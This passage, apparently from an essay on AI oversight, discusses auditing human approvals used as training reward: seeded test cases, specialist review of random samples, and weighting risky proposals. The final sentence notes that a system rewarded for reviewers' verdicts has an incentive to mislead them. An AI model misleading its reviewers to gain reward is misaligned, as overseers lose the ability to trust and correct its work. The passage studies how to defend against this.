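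Mitchell and colleagues would use approvals in training only if someone audits them against an independent measure of how well people review. For example, a company could discard approvals from anyone who does badly on seeded cases. Or it could leave everyday approvals out of training and base the reward on the verdicts of specialists, who would investigate a random sample of proposals after their results are known. A hurried approval would then earn the system nothing directly, although it would still help the system if the company also rewarded finished tasks.

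Such audits are slow and expensive. If specialists audited a random ten of each day's 400 proposals, they would see a bad one about once a week. The company could audit more of the riskiest proposals and give each of them less weight, so that the sample still represented the whole. It would also need seeded cases for the specialists, because a system rewarded for their verdicts has the same incentive to mislead them as it had to mislead the reviewer.
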